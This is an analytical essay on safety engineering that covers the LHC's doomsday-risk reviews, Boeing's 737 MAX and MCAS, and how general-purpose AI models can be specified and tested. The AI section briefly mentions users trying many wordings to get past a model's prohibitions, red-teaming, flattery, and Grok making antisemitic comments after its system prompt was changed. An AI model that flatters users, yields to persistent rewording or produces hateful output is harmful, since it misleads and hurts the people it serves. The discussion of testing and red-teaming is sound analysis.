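Some people feared that the collider might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. They also worried about a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand through the universe. Physicists had already reviewed such scenarios in 1999 for a smaller American collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). In 2008, Physics World reported that Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop CERN's machine from starting.

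CERN's management had commissioned a safety review in 2003 and ordered an update before the launch. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, confirmed the earlier conclusion that there was no danger. Their main argument uses cosmic rays, fast particles from space:

1. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary proton matches a collision in the LHC if it has an energy of at least 10^17 electronvolts.
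2. About 5 × 10^−14 cosmic rays of that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Over the Earth's whole surface and 4.5 billion years, this makes more than 3 × 10^22 hits.
3. Each of the two largest detectors was expecting about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime, so the Earth has already been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface area, has been through a billion.
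4. The Earth and the Sun still exist, so collisions of this kind do not destroy planets or stars.

The comparison with cosmic rays has a weak point, which is the speed of the particles produced. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass through the Earth, whereas two protons in the collider meet head-on and could create a particle slow enough to stay in the Earth.

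Ellis and colleagues gave several reasons why black holes made by the collider would not endanger the Earth. Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate almost instantly through Hawking radiation, although nobody has observed this directly. If they didn't evaporate, most would have an electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped and survived charged ones made by cosmic rays. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even stable, neutral black holes. If such black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long before the stars reached their observed ages. In the remaining scenarios, the black holes would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years.

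Ellis and colleagues based their assessment of strangelets partly on measurements at RHIC. These suggested that the LHC would be less likely than RHIC to produce strangelets, because its collisions would be at least as hot and have a lower density of protons and neutrons. They compared the chance of producing a strangelet to that of producing an ice cube in a furnace.

### What if the argument is wrong?

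Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did not identify an error in this reasoning. They objected that a safety argument gives the probability of disaster only if the argument itself is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If its argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument leaves a one in 1,000 chance of disaster, that possibility alone contributes a risk of one in a million. The true risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

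Such mistakes do happen. An influential analysis of strangelets at RHIC put the risk below two in a billion per year. In 2005, five years after the machine started running, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When they corrected for this, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held despite the flaw, which is mildly reassuring about what happens when such arguments fail.

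Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from CERN's collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of a disaster that killed everyone would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

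One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. The same answer could be used to defend the collider if every known theory makes a dangerous black hole impossible. But physicists built the collider to look for things that known theories might miss, so I would not say it is closer to the pencil than to a real threat.

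A better reply is that several arguments support the collider's safety, and Ord and colleagues accepted much of it. They praised a paper by Giddings and Mangano, on which the 2008 review drew, because its arguments about evaporation, electric charge and dense stars back one another up. These arguments are not fully independent, but the connection between the first two helps, because black holes would lose their charge by a process much like Hawking radiation. If Hawking radiation doesn't exist, they would probably stay charged, and the Earth would have stopped the ones made by cosmic rays.

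I think the criticism of CERN's public certainty is more justified than the criticism of its decision to start the collider. Robert Aymar, CERN's director general, said on 5 September 2008 that "any suggestion that it might present a risk is pure fiction" (CERN, 2008). Two weeks later a solder joint failed, and Aymar called the accident ["unforeseen"]. The failure isn't evidence about black holes, but it does show that CERN's experts could miss things.

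The reviewers' independence also matters. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 review, and four of its five authors worked in CERN's theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had also co-written the black hole paper that the review relied on. The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member states' governments, then asked for an independent opinion. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five outside physicists who provided it, one of them a Nobel laureate. The full committee of 20 unanimously agreed with them.

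The review was a real second check, but physicists advising a physics laboratory may share its assumptions and its hopes for the machine. Ord and colleagues wanted people from other disciplines to take part. They also suggested a "red team" to argue that the danger was real. CERN's account of the review does not mention anything similar.

### Why CERN invested so much in protection

The simplest explanation is that CERN would have suffered most of the damage itself. In the precaution model, λ was close to 1 for damage to the machine. Schmidt warns that a single accident could interrupt operation for years, and the physicists had no second collider to use in the meantime. Protection also let them do more physics. Sakharov argues that tested safeguards let a collider run in a wider range of conditions, since operators can raise the beam's intensity only as far as they trust the beam dump to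 absorb it.

CERN could also specify how the collider should work without knowing what it would discover. For example, engineers could require a beam to leave the ring within a millisecond of a fault, and test whether it did. The feared black holes and strangelets were the exception. There, the discovery itself would have been the hazard, so CERN had to rely on arguments instead of tests.

The member states' contribution is harder to judge. The Council's president asked for the second opinion on collisions, so government oversight mattered there. But Guaglio and colleagues derived their reliability targets from repair times and spare magnets, and do not mention any demand from governments.

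Authority over the machine was fairly clear. A working group had coordinated its protection since 2000, eight years before the first beam. Once commissioning began, a smaller panel with a representative from each main protection system decided on changes to alarm limits and guided each increase in beam intensity. Wenninger reports that management almost always accepted the panel's recommendations.

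Small research groups rarely have permanent protection staff or a panel that can hold back an experiment. They also tend to have less at stake as a group, because an explosion that maims a student may destroy only a few grams of product. They could still copy the parts of CERN's approach that take fewer resources, such as writing down a limit before an experiment and having somebody else check it. CERN itself did not always have an independent check, since according to Wenninger, the expert responsible for a protection system usually tested it too.

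## The Boeing 737 MAX

CERN's engineers set strict limits on how their machine could fail even though they had no customer. Boeing developed the 737 MAX for customers who could say exactly what they wanted, in an industry with detailed safety rules and a regulator that could refuse to approve the aircraft. The MAX entered service in May 2017. On 29 October 2018, one flown by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

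The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of how this happened, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its harsher judgements of individual managers therefore deserve some caution. But it quotes internal emails and test records at length, and other investigations reached the same conclusions on the main technical points.

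### What the airlines wanted

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing was planning an entirely new aircraft, and in January 2011 the head of its airliner division told employees that he could hardly find a business case for putting new engines on the old 737. American Airlines had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but that spring its head reportedly phoned Boeing to warn that the airline was about to order hundreds from Airbus. In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus and promised to take 200 from Boeing, including 100 of a re-engined 737 that Boeing had not yet launched. One analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

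Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has five levels of training for pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft. Level B can consist of a computer course and a test, while the highest level requires a full flight simulator or a real aircraft. Simulator sessions cost money and take pilots off the schedule, so Boeing made Level B a design objective for the MAX.

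In December 2011 Boeing backed this objective with a contract, agreeing to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots of the previous 737. By January 2017 Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and $391 million.

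The specification that the FAA not require simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737 to the MAX was precise, since anyone could check whether it had been met. But it gave Boeing a reason to keep the differences between the two aircraft small, or at least to make them look small.

### From bigger engines to MCAS

Boeing designed the 737 in the 1960s to sit close to the ground, because passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage by hand. The engines on the version before the MAX cleared the runway by only 17 inches. To fit larger engines on the MAX, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

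This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust when the nose was already high pushed it higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep test turn, pilots pulling back on the control column also felt its resistance decrease, but FAA rules require a smooth response. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not solve the problem.

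Partly to meet a safety rule, Boeing then added the software that introduced the hazard, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When MCAS received a high angle-of-attack reading, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

The first version of MCAS worked only at high speed, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees.

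The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. These sensors are exposed, and birds and airport equipment sometimes damage them. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

A second sensor makes it much less likely that the software will wrongly push the nose down. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor gives a falsely high reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one sensor will wrongly push the nose down equally often. If it acts only when two independent sensors both read high, the rate falls to one flight in 10 billion.

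Boeing already had a more cautious design. Its KC-46 refuelling tanker for the US Air Force also had a system called MCAS:

| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One |
| Movements of the stabiliser | One per activation | Could repeat |
| Power to push the nose down | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time |
| How pilots could stop it | Pull back on the control column | Follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser |

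The FAA's *Preliminary Summary* of its later review of the MAX lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing analysed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not, and concluded that the danger was not serious enough to require a second sensor. This conclusion depended on pilots reacting within about four seconds, which Boeing's documents gave as a typical time, matching FAA guidance. A pilot who reacted that quickly could cut the power to the stabiliser and fly on.

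But in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this finding in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots, and no rule required it to.

A better response would have been to treat reaction time as a range. If one professional test pilot needed more than ten seconds, some airline pilots would too, especially if they had never heard of MCAS and several other alarms were sounding. After the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that it had not used a simulator before certification to test the combined effects of such failures on pilots. It also had not repeated its failure analysis after making MCAS more powerful in 2016.

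Several engineers came close to finding the problem. In December 2015, one asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had repeatedly worked against a test pilot during a flight, another engineer asked what would happen with a faulty reading, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Most of those present at a review meeting that month did not consider the repeated activation a significant concern, and it appears in the meeting notes as an "easy fix" with "no real requirement violation".

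Boeing's specification for MCAS did cover harm. It ruled out "any objectionable interaction" with the way pilots flew the aircraft, and it also required that MCAS never hinder a pilot who was pulling out of a dive. The first requirement is vague in the same way as asking for a heater that is "safe if knocked over", because engineers can disagree about what counts as objectionable. The second is clearer, and MCAS violated it in both crashes.

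The Lion Air aircraft's last two flights show how much depended on the crew's knowledge. The day before the crash, it flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly fitted, faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down, and an off-duty pilot in the spare seat told the crew to switch off the stabiliser's power. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had cut the power. The next day's crew had no such help, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

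On the Denpasar flight, it took a third pilot to work out what was wrong, and airlines do not normally carry one on such flights. This weakens any argument Boeing could make from the flight that pilots could handle the failure.

### What the training requirement changed

The clearest case of the training requirement affecting a safety decision concerned a synthetic airspeed indicator, not MCAS. An engineer proposed the indicator in 2013. It calculates speed by computer so that pilots or software can check the measured speed against it, and Boeing already used one on its 787. According to the House committee, managers rejected the idea because of its cost and because it could have jeopardised the aim of avoiding simulator training.

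The requirement also affected how Boeing described MCAS. In 2013 employees met to discuss the name. According to an email summarising the meeting, presenting MCAS as new could have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep the name internally but to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim. Three years later, on the day its managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the Boeing pilot who made the request did.

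Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA by name and as a "new" system, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version during test flights. The committee accepts that Boeing disclosed a good deal, but objects that the information was scattered and that Boeing had a commercial reason to play down what was new.

The requirement does not explain everything. I found no document showing that Boeing chose a single sensor to save money or avoid training. Boeing made the increase to 2.5 degrees to address a handling problem near stalls, and the belief that a faulty reading would shut MCAS down was simply a mistake. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later said he had not known that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react.

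Still, the training requirement made such mistakes harder to correct. An engineer who insisted that MCAS was dangerous would also have been giving a reason for simulator training. In the precaution model, a developer can underestimate p, the probability of an accident, because it lacks information. Under Boeing's contract with Southwest, some of that information could cost Boeing money.

Some customers wanted more training, and in 2017 several foreign airlines asked Boeing about simulator sessions for their pilots. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 strongly opposed the idea, talked at least one airline out of it, and later boasted to a colleague of saving the company "a sick amount of $$$$". Customers therefore disagreed about training, and Boeing had a stronger financial reason to listen to those who wanted less.

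### Certification as a check on demand

The FAA was supposed to provide the check that customers did not. It can refuse to certify an aircraft no matter how many airlines have ordered it. Its guidance for smaller aircraft also includes a good principle for cases like MCAS, that the failure of a single component should not result in a catastrophic condition.

But the FAA delegates much of its work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Delegation is sensible because the manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best. However, at least four of these representatives knew about the ten-second test, and none told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure".

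After the crashes, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities reviewed the certification. The panel concluded in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing's certification documents would not have shown the FAA's technical staff how MCAS worked or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing had not updated some of them after the redesign. The panel thought that if the staff had understood MCAS, they would probably have required a special paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA required 88 such papers for the MAX, none specifically about MCAS.

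The panel also blamed the FAA. It found that the agency had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019) and concluded that the FAA's "limited involvement" had left it unable to properly assess Boeing's plans for MCAS (AIN, 2019).

More specialists might not have been enough. In a separate dispute over the MAX, at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the cable to the rudder, but their managers approved the design.

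A draft FAA review after the first crash found gaps in Boeing's submissions but no breach of the rules. If that is right, Boeing could follow the certification process and still produce an aircraft that one bad sensor could bring down. The age of the design contributed. Boeing applied to amend the 737's existing certificate, and the FAA let it omit a modern system for displaying and ranking alerts, partly because of its cost. That system might have helped the crews sort out conflicting warnings.

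### The position in 2026

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with software that compares readings from both sensors. It required simulator training for pilots after all. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft without a pilot's command. The law also penalises managers who pressure the FAA's representatives inside companies, but it still lets the FAA delegate work to them.

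The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial in November 2025, when a judge dropped it at the Justice Department's request while stating that he disagreed (@Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*). In August 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reported that Boeing had admitted full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in open court. *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* (Ryan, 2026) describes a separate fund of $444.5 million for the estates of all 346 victims, an average of about $1.3 million each.

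Customers have also sued, with subsidiaries of Norwegian Air claiming that Boeing overstated the MAX's safety to sell them the plane, according to Law360's *Norwegian Air Affiliates Seek Boeing Exec Depo In 737 Case*. Shareholders have had less success with lawsuits over a later accident, in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight. A Delaware court dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors and officers (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*), and a federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that investors could not sue as a class (Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026)).

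These cases give a rough idea of λ, the share of the harm that Boeing had to expect to pay for. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that a jury awarded $29 million to the family of one Ethiopian Airlines passenger. If Boeing paid that much for each of the 346 people killed, it would owe about $10 billion, or 25 times the most it could have owed Southwest. One verdict is a poor guide to what other families received, and the total leaves out the cost of the grounding. Even so, the comparison suggests that low liability was not the main problem. Boeing stood to lose far more from a crash than from simulator training, but its managers did not believe a crash was likely.

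### Fraher's safety pull

Before the MAX entered service, Amy Fraher, a former Navy aviator and airline pilot, argued that neither technology push nor market demand is enough in a dangerous industry. In *Technology-push, market-demand and the missing safety-pull*, Fraher (2015) proposes a third factor, safety pull. She describes it as "organisationally supported reflexivity", meaning that the people who develop a technology and those who use it on the front line think through together, with their organisations' backing, how it might change the operators' work, including in risky ways nobody expected.

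Her only evidence is the crash of American Airlines Flight 587. On 12 November 2001, the Airbus A300-600 took off from New York and flew into the turbulent wake of an earlier airliner. *The Crash of AA587* (Ladkin, 2004) reports that the rudder swung fully from side to side five times in about seven seconds, and that the overload broke off the tail fin. The crash killed all 260 people on board and five on the ground.

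The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, spent three years on the case. According to Fraher's summary, the board found that experienced pilots had broken the aircraft, largely because of what they had learned in American Airlines' advanced simulators. It also named the design of the rudder system as a contributing factor. Pilots could practise vigorous rudder movements in a simulator without discovering that these could break a real aircraft's fin.

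Fraher opens her paper with two quotations that illustrate the gap. An Airbus vice-president said that an improperly trained pilot "can break any airplane". The American Airlines captain in charge of A300 standards said that most pilots believed the aircraft had systems to protect its structure. The manufacturer and the airline each had part of the relevant knowledge, but evidently not enough of it had reached the pilots.

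The concept fits some of the MAX story. Airline pilots could not question MCAS because they did not know it existed, and Boeing discouraged airlines that asked for more training. But it fits other parts badly. Boeing's test pilots and engineers discussed repeated activation together, which looks like the collaboration Fraher recommends, and concluded that crews would cope. Fraher could fairly answer that test pilots are not front-line operators, but that distinction also shows how easily one can adjust the concept to suit the outcome.

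After almost any accident, an investigator can find a conversation that should have taken place and call it a missing safety pull, so one crash cannot show that the lack of safety pull causes accidents. That would require comparing organisations that have more of this collaboration with those that have less, or at least studying some new technologies that an airline introduced successfully. Few researchers seem to have taken up the idea, and the University of Birmingham's page for Fraher's paper lists one citation.

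I think safety pull is more useful for describing one kind of safety work than for explaining why organisations do it. Liability, regulation and the authority to stop a project better explain why a company would pay for the collaboration or act on what it learned. Fraher adds a practical question for any new system, which is whether the people who will operate it have seen how it fails.

### Why flying is safe anyway

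One objection to using the MAX as evidence is that commercial aviation has many demanding customers and is among the safest forms of transport. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million.

The MAX did much worse. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 MAX aircraft with an inoperative sensor alert. These made up more than 80% of the MAX fleet, so the fleet had at most about 250 aircraft. Even if all of them had flown five times a day for the 17 months since the first passenger flight, they would have made about 650,000 flights. One fatal crash in 650,000 flights is about nine times the industry's 2024 rate. A single crash is a weak basis for a rate, but a second followed within five months.

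The objection still rules out any simple claim that need-driven industries neglect safety. Issues in Science and Technology's *Improving Air Safety* credits manufacturers, airlines and governments jointly with improving pilot training, aircraft reliability, navigation and weather information. By November 2024, American carriers had gone 23 years since their last major disaster, Flight 587 (Ask the Pilot's *Counting Up, Counting Down* (2024)). That run ended in January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people.

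All these influences worked at once, so nobody can divide the credit precisely, but each contributed something different. Need provided money and a motive, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous and a crash destroys an expensive aircraft. Regulation set a minimum level of safety that no airline could give up in exchange for a lower price. Accident investigation provided knowledge and spread lessons from one company's crash to its competitors, whereas owners of steam boilers had little reason to share such lessons with one another.

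A weakness of investigation is that it usually begins only after an accident. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, but the crew managed to land. The authorities did not enforce an adequate repair, and two years later the same fault destroyed another DC-10 near Paris, killing 346 people, the same number as the two MAX crashes combined. Washington Monthly called this the "blood-on-the-runway" approach to safety.

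In December 2018, six weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The Ethiopian Airlines crash followed three months later, and the FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

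## Specifying and testing general-purpose AI models

Boeing's engineers knew what the 737 MAX was for and could list the speeds, weights and weather it would have to handle. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose AI model, because one person may ask it to fix a spreadsheet and another may ask it whether to leave a marriage. If safety engineering has to start from a purpose, it may be impossible for a model with no fixed purpose.

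### How developers make a general-purpose model

A developer first trains a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. The result can continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company next trains the model on ideal responses from people or existing models. It then has the model respond to many prompts, rates the responses with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

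Nobody writes instructions telling a general-purpose AI model how to translate Finnish or find a bug in a program. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of defining them beforehand. Discovery can continue after release, because a model may gain new abilities when someone connects it to new tools or words a request differently.

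### The argument that nobody can test an undefined system

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that this way of building AI is inherently unsafe. Their target is the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could match people at most intellectual work. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises their paper of the same name, and Globaia paraphrases the part about testing. The argument has four steps:

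1. To test whether a system is safe, engineers need to know what job it will do and under what conditions.
2. The developers of AGI want a system that can do any task under any circumstances.
3. Such a system has no defined job or conditions.
4. Therefore nobody can design proper tests for it, and it is unsafe.

Gebru and Torres call such systems "unscoped" and urge researchers to build well-defined ones instead. In the same paper, they claim that seven ideologies, including transhumanism and longtermism, drive the pursuit of AGI and have roots in eugenics. The argument about testing does not depend on this claim about history and motives, because an undefined system is just as hard to test whatever its developers believe.

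Other researchers agree that the goal is poorly defined. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes disagreement about what AGI is. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more formally that the term has no definite meaning until somebody specifies which tasks count, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Even then, a system that qualifies for one mix of tasks may not qualify for a very slightly different one.

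*A Definition of AGI* (2025) supplies the missing list of tasks and sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This makes the goal much less vague, but a perfect score would show only that a system was capable, not that it was safe, since a well-educated adult can also be dangerous.

The first step of the argument is sound for a statistical reason. Suppose testers take 3,000 random prompts from last month's conversations and the model gives no dangerous response. As with the heater's cut-off switch, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one response in 1,000 is dangerous, but only while people keep using the model in the same way. If 1% of conversations concern personal crises, and the model responds dangerously only in 5% of those, its overall rate is one in 2,000. If crises grow to 20% of conversations, the same model's rate rises to one in 100.

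Testers cannot feasibly evaluate every possible use of a general-purpose AI model, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024).

The last step is weaker because it moves from "nobody can test every use" to "nobody can test properly at all". Developers know a lot about how people use an existing chatbot, and they can test the common uses and the most dangerous ones. Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that customers can also use the product in all the ways that weren't tested. A developer may sell one product for both programming and bereavement support while having strong evidence about the first use and almost none about the second.

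A well-defined purpose does not guarantee good testing. The 737 MAX had one, and its tests still missed a fatal hazard. CERN's physicists had an open-ended purpose, but their engineers controlled the beam's energy and intensity and could test against those limits. A model's developer has much less control over operating conditions, because millions of users decide what to type.

### Dobbe's argument that models cannot be safe on their own

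*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) raises a different objection, which would apply even to a model with a complete list of tasks. Drawing on the work of Nancy Leveson, who compared software with steam boilers, the paper argues that safety belongs to a whole system in use, including the people who operate it and the rules they work under. A model is only one component, so nobody can say whether it is safe without knowing the rest of the system.

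Dobbe thinks AI developers often confuse safety with reliability. A facial recognition system that almost never makes a mistake could help a government persecute a minority more effectively. Weather forecasts for aviation, by contrast, are often wrong, but flying stays safe because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes.

General-purpose models are also subject to what Dobbe, following Leveson, calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can build, but software has no comparable physical limit, so developers keep adding functions and then patches for the problems those functions cause. Eventually nobody understands what the software should and should not do. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler, purpose-built systems would often be better where lives are at stake.

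The point about systems is right, and the heater that met its specification but failed on deep carpets is a simple example. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* gives an AI example. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made frequent antisemitic comments after an unauthorised change to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. Tests of the model with the old instructions could not have revealed this problem.

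However, calling safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron goes too far. Some harms depend very little on context. For example, working instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous in almost anybody's hands. The weather forecasts also show that a safe system can include an unreliable component with no safety claim of its own. Dobbe accepts this and suggests that designers could sometimes tolerate unsafe outputs if the rest of the system stops them from causing harm. Dobbe also objects to relying on lay users to prevent that harm. Once developers know that a model malfunctions in a certain way, they can foresee the harm even if the user cannot.

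A company that runs its own chatbot chooses the interface, the standing instructions and the age limits, and it can observe how people use the product. It therefore has a system in use that it can analyse for hazards, and it can't defend itself by saying that it only makes a component.

### Specifying harms instead of uses

Engineers can start a hazard analysis from a harm and work backwards, as they did with the carpet fire, rather than start from a list of uses. There are far fewer serious harms than possible uses. OpenAI forbids its models to generate sexual content involving minors, regardless of who asks or why. It could write that rule without predicting what else people would do with the model, just as the Texas Tech professors could limit a batch to 100 milligrams without knowing how the explosive would behave.

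This is a strong reply to Gebru and Torres, because a tester can say clearly whether a response breaks such a rule. But a prohibition applies to every possible prompt, and testers can try only some of them. A heater's safety switch guards against accidents, whereas a model must also withstand users who deliberately look for exceptions. A determined user may try hundreds of wordings until one works, so a low failure rate on ordinary prompts is weak evidence that the model will withstand such attempts. Developers therefore employ "red teams", people who attack the model before its release.

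Prohibitions also work badly when the same answer helps one person and harms another. A nurse and a poisoner may both want to know the lethal dose of a drug. Developers can forbid the worst cases, but they need another way to handle the rest.

A second reply is that developers, although they discover capabilities late, can decide in advance which safeguards they will add before release if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous capability, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon. The laboratories' safety frameworks follow this approach. The developer needs to know only what the model can do, not what it is for. Lee and colleagues caution that such thresholds are often incomplete, overlapping or dependent on context. The thresholds also cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, and even CERN's engineers, whose machine was far simpler, underestimated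 how badly a helium leak could damage it.

### What a test can check in a behaviour document

Developers can also describe how a model should behave in general. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Chan writes that only these two companies have published such documents.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec contains hard rules, which no user or developer can override, and a larger set of defaults, which they can. For instance, a model should be polite by default, but a user may ask it for a roast. A "chain of command" settles conflicts by ranking OpenAI's instructions above developers', and developers' above users'. A good specification should lead two honest testers to the same verdict. OpenAI wants something close to this, with rules clear enough that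 one reader could write a response to a realistic prompt and another would recognise whether it follows them.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. It acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that rules make a model's actions more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few "hard constraints" for especially high-stakes behaviour. Otherwise, it explains its reasons and hopes that Claude will apply them sensibly, because rule-writers cannot anticipate every situation. This directly addresses the problem of unlisted uses, but makes the model somewhat harder to test. Anthropic also concedes, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that the constitution will probably be unclear, underspecified or even contradictory in places.

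Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that some Claude models for specialised uses do not fully fit the document. It adds that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals, and promises to be open about the differences, for example in the system cards it publishes with its models.

The two companies' requirements vary widely in how well anyone can test them:

| Intended behaviour | What a tester can check | What stays uncertain |
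|---|---|---|
| Obey a developer who wants every reply to be a single haiku | Whether the reply is one haiku | Whether the model obeys other instructions as well |
| Never generate sexual content involving minors | Whether any test prompt produces it | Whether an untried prompt would |
| Do not flatter users | Whether the model praises bad ideas in sample conversations | Where warmth ends and flattery begins |
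| Avoid drastic or irreversible actions | What the model does in simulated tasks | What it would do in a real and unfamiliar one |

The haiku example comes from OpenAI's own tests. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a note on what counts as compliance. The model GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking passed 89% of the time. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 87% of the time, so the pass rate did not rise with every newer model.

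GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it was also the grader, which may have helped it. People did check the grading notes against responses they had labelled themselves. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores do not weight clauses by importance or by how often the situations arise. They also used everyday prompts rather than attempts to trick the model.

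The sample is also small, averaging fewer than three conversations per clause. A model that broke a clause in one conversation out of five would still pass all three tests about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). These tests can show that one model generally follows the document better than another, but there are too few to show that a model reliably follows any given clause. OpenAI has more detailed tests for some risks.

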